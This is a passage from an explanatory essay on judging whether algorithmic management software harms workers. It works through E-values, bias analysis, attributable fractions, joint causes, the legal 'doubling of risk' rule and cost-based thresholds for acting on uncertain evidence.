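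Nilsson and colleagues reasonably argue that reverse causation is less likely for accidents than for distress, because an accident is a single event rather than a lasting condition. But they asked about accidents in the past year and about the software people were currently working under. Someone who hurt their back in a depot with little monitoring and then moved to a heavily monitored one would count as an injured, highly exposed worker.

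Causation is a good explanation for these findings, but biased reporting and recruitment are serious alternatives. Evidence on timing and from experiments would help most to distinguish between these explanations, but researchers lack it.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Critics of any survey can suggest a confounder that nobody measured. The E-value indicates how strong it would have to be. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, define it as the minimum risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both the exposure and the outcome, beyond the factors already adjusted for, to explain an association away completely. For a risk ratio (RR) above 1.0, the formula is:

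E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value for the Swedish ratio of 2.12 is 2.12 + √(2.12 × 1.12), or about 3.7. A hidden factor such as night work could therefore account for the whole association if it was about 3.7 times as common among highly exposed workers and made distress about 3.7 times as likely. The same formula gives about 2.3 for the lower limit of the confidence interval, 1.49, so a factor with both ratios at about 2.3 could be enough to make the result statistically non-significant.

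The same method gives the maximum bias that a weaker confounder could cause. Suppose 60% of highly exposed workers and 20% of the comparison group work nights, a ratio of 3, and night work doubles the risk of distress. The maximum bias is (3 × 2) / (3 + 2 − 1) = 1.5, so the true ratio would be at least 2.12 / 1.5 = 1.4. The bias with these percentages would be smaller. Night work would multiply the risk of distress by 1.6 among highly exposed workers and by 1.2 in the comparison group, a bias of 1.6 / 1.2 = 1.33, so the true ratio would be about 1.6.

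The Swedish researchers found a ratio for distress of 2.75 before any adjustment. Adjusting for ten variables, including age, income and country of birth, reduced it to 2.12, so together these variables had inflated it by a factor of 1.3. Unmeasured variables would have to inflate it by a further factor of 2.12 to explain the rest. Confounding alone seems unlikely to do that, although lifting, night shifts and poor management could together inflate the ratio considerably.

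An E-value also depends on which exposure levels are compared. Among the same Swedish workers, going from the lowest to the highest answer on one questionnaire item gave a ratio of 1.12, which has an E-value of only about 1.5. VanderWeele and colleagues defend this dependence, arguing that groups with very different exposures probably also differ more in other ways, so results from comparing them need a larger margin of safety.

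Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, are more critical. They point out that the E-value is calculated only from the observed ratio, so it contains no information about which confounders exist. As an example, they used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether people who took anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. They assumed that the 14 factors in the records were the only confounders, so that adjusting for all of them gave the true ratio, 1.15. Without adjustment, the ratio was 1.24, with an E-value of 1.79. The 14 confounders together had associations of at least 9.9 with painkiller use and 261 with diagnosis, far above 1.79, yet they biased the ratio by only 7%. Confounders that exceed the E-value may therefore bias the ratio only slightly. A high E-value can also be falsely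 reassuring, because many modest confounders may together exceed it.

The E-value is even less help with the Swedish survey's other problems, because it covers only confounding. If distressed workers over-report monitoring, or if unhappy, heavily managed workers are more likely to answer an advertisement, the survey can find an association even without confounding. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) extends the method to confounding, selection and misreporting together. If the misreporting concerns health, the formula has seven measures of bias, and the combined E-value is the size all seven would need to reach to explain the association. It is about 1.5 for the Swedish ratio and about 1.3 for the lower limit, so several weak biases together could explain an association that confounding alone could explain only if it were strong. The version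 for misreported exposure works only for rare outcomes, so it does not suit this survey, in which distress affected 23% of the sample.

Neither method deals with reverse causation, because when distress itself changes the exposure, there is no third factor whose strength anyone could calculate.

### How many cases does it cause?

Once researchers accept that an exposure is harmful, they can estimate how much harm it does. The attributable fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure:

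Attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

With a ratio of 2.12, the attributable fraction among the exposed is 1.12 / 2.12 = 53%. At the lower limit of 1.49, it is 33%. So if the Swedish association is entirely causal and free of bias, algorithmic management accounts for about half of the distress in the high-exposure group. If the association is an artefact, the true share is zero, but the formula still gives 53%.

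A high percentage of distressed workers in a small group may still amount to few people. The number in each group below is an estimate based on the published percentages and unadjusted ratios.

| Exposure | Workers | Distressed | Adjusted ratio | Attributable fraction | Attributable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No or low | 553 | 93 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Moderate | 333 | 91 | 1.50 | 33% | 30 |
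| High | 84 | 39 | 2.12 | 53% | 21 |
| All | 970 | 223 | – | 23% | 51 |

The moderate group accounts for more of the harm than the high group because it is four times as large. A company that protected only its most heavily managed workers would prevent less than half of the harm.

In the European survey, where 28% of workers reported stress, depression or anxiety, the share attributable to the software is much smaller. If each function multiplies the odds by 1.06, the software would account for about 4% of those cases, or 11 in every 1,000 workers. The rougher figure of 1.2 per function, which is not adjusted for time pressure and other stressors, raises this to about 12%, or 34 in every 1,000. Even the lower figure would mean many people across Europe, but a slight bias could easily produce an estimate this small.

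These surveys counted people who were distressed at the time or had been unwell during the past year, so a higher number of cases can reflect slower recovery as well as new distress. If software made nobody newly distressed but doubled the time people took to recover, distress would be about twice as common on any given day, and the formula would attribute half of it to the software. An employer should then concentrate on helping people recover. The 53% also compares high exposure with little or none, so it does not predict the effect of keeping the scanners and only lowering the target.

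### When two causes need each other

Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose a warehouse company has robots that bring shelves to its pickers and software that disciplines slow workers. With neither or only one of these, 4% of pickers get hurt in a year. With both, 10% get hurt, perhaps because only the combination makes people reach quickly for hours without a pause.

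| Conditions for 1,000 pickers | Injuries | Prevented, compared with having both |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and speed discipline | 100 | – |
| Speed discipline only | 40 | 60 |
| Robots only | 40 | 60 |
| Neither | 40 | 60 |

Removing the robots would prevent 60% of the 100 injuries, and so would ending the discipline. The shares add up to 120% because both include the same 60 injuries, each of which needed both causes. Doing both would still prevent only those 60.

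Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe causes as components of a set that produces disease only when it is complete, so the apparent strength of one cause depends on how common the other components are. If only 10% of pickers who work with robots also face speed discipline, their average injury risk is 4.6%, and robots appear to raise injuries by 15%. If 90% face it, the average is 9.4%, and robots appear to more than double injuries. Two careful studies of the same robots could therefore disagree because speed discipline was more common at one company than at the other.

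There is no scientific answer to whether the robots or the software caused the 60 injuries. The company can choose whichever remedy costs less or has other benefits. Here it could keep the robots, which reduce walking, and stop punishing workers for being slow.

### Did it injure this worker?

In an ordinary civil lawsuit, a claimant usually has to show a probability above 50% that the defendant caused the harm. The attributable fraction passes 50% when the risk ratio passes 2.0, and some American courts have turned this into a "doubling of risk" rule. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a list of cases compiled by the legal website Schachtman Law, quotes a 1982 ruling about a swine flu vaccine and Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The court held that if vaccination more than doubled the risk, it was probably responsible for a given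 case among vaccinated people. Other judges have disagreed. The list includes a 1999 appeals ruling on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that rejected a trial court's similar reasoning.

The Swedish results show how arbitrary the rule can be. A highly exposed worker with distress would narrowly pass, because a ratio of 2.12 implies 53%, while one who had an accident would narrowly fail, because 1.92 implies 48%. But the confidence intervals run from 33% to 67% for distress and from 18% to 67% for accidents, so either worker could be above or below the 50% threshold.

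Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, raise a more basic objection that applies even to a perfect study. An exposure can harm someone without adding to the number of cases by the end of the study, by bringing forward a disease they would have developed later anyway.

In one example, a group of soldiers is exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 develop leukaemia, although only 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess is six, or 25% of the cases. The radiation may have caused those six and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, including six that would otherwise have occurred just after the study ended, in which case it harmed all 24 soldiers. Both possibilities produce the same totals, so even a larger study could not distinguish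 them without knowledge of how radiation causes leukaemia.

Speed targets might well act in this way, because tendons wear out with use. Suppose a target halves the time it takes each picker to develop a shoulder injury. If injuries occur at a constant rate, the rate ratio is exactly 2.0 and the formula gives 50%, so every claimant would narrowly fail the test even though the target harmed all of them. Greenland and Robins conclude that using the excess share of cases as the probability of causation is biased against claimants. The amount of healthy time people lose might be a better measure of the damage. Researchers can estimate the average loss if they have a good comparison group, but not the loss for one particular worker.

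In another post, Schachtman Law defends the doubling rule, calling Greenland's objections speculative and arguing that the claimant still has the burden of proof. It adds that if there is serious evidence that an exposure affects some people differently, researchers can study that subgroup, and its risk ratio will be relevant. Courts need a way to decide cases when biology can't identify the victims. But the burden of proof determines only who loses when the probability that the exposure caused the harm is unknown, and it doesn't make a rate ratio equal to that probability.

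Evidence about the individual can help show whether the software caused the harm. If Ana's shoulder pain began three weeks after her target rose from 300 to 400, eased when she was on leave and returned when she went back to work, her claim is stronger than the group average suggests. It is weaker if she had seen a doctor about her shoulder before she took the job. App records may be more useful after a crash, for example if they show that a courier was accepting an order on the phone two seconds before hitting a car.

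Some compensation schemes avoid the 50% threshold. Greenland and Robins describe a proposal from the 1980s to pay every exposed patient the attributable fraction of the full amount. For highly exposed workers with frequent pain, the Swedish ratio of 1.54 implies an attributable fraction of 35%. The doubling rule would give these workers nothing, whereas the proportional scheme would give each of them 35% of their loss. The total would be about right if the target only added cases, but too low if it also made other cases start earlier. Workers whose pain had nothing to do with the software would also receive money.

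Compensation is harder to divide when an injury has joint causes. If Ana's injury would not have happened without both the robots and the discipline, each was fully responsible in a causal sense, and charging the robot supplier and the employer 60% of her losses each would pay her more than she lost. Greenland and Robins regard the division as a legal rather than a scientific question. They note that in 1988, smokers with lung cancer who had also worked with asbestos usually received full compensation from the party responsible for the asbestos.

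Gastwirth (2005) explains in *Epidemiology as Legal Evidence* that eligibility for workers' compensation generally requires less scientific certainty than some other legal claims do.

### How much proof is enough to act?

One view is that governments should wait for proof of causation before they restrict how employers use software. The Washington State judge who dismissed the citations against Amazon applied such a standard, because a regulator that accuses a company of breaking the law should have to prove it. Without proof, a government might also ban monitoring when understaffing is the real cause of distress, which would cost money and leave workers just as distressed. The ban might also remove software that enforces rest breaks or detects dangerous driving.

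Others, including Aloisi and De Stefano, argue that employers should assess and reduce the risks now. Müller and colleagues want employers to include algorithmic management in assessments of psychosocial risk, explain their systems to workers and let workers challenge the results, but acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether such measures protect health. Supporters of this view fear that people will get hurt for years while researchers argue about confounders. Waiting may not even produce the proof, since employers hold most of the data and decide whether to run trials.

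Hill thought the strength of evidence needed for action should depend on the consequences of being wrong. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because little harm would follow if the suspicion proved false. He would replace a suspect oil in a workplace on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or the food they liked. He added that incomplete knowledge was no excuse for postponing action that seemed necessary on the existing evidence.

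Suppose that a warehouse's speed target, if it is harmful, injures 20 people a year, and that each injury costs €20,000 in treatment, lost pay and lost work, or €400,000 a year in total. Ending automatic warnings would cost €20,000 a year, lowering the target would cost €200,000, and either measure alone would prevent all 20 injuries. Ending the warnings is then worthwhile if the probability that the target is harmful exceeds 5% (20,000 / 400,000), while lowering the target is worthwhile only if that probability exceeds 50%. Someone who thought the probability was 30% should therefore end the warnings but leave the target unchanged, at least until there was better evidence.

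The calculation does not account for who bears the costs. The employer bears most of the cost of a slower warehouse, while injured workers and public health services bear much of the cost of a fast one. A company that considers only its own costs will therefore demand more proof of harm before slowing the work than society should. This is a reason for the law to require risk assessments and inexpensive, reversible precautions on weaker evidence than it requires for fines or damages. A company can be required to assess risks without being accused of causing an injury. If the assessment leads it to lower targets at some sites before others, comparing those sites can also provide the experimental evidence that is now missing.
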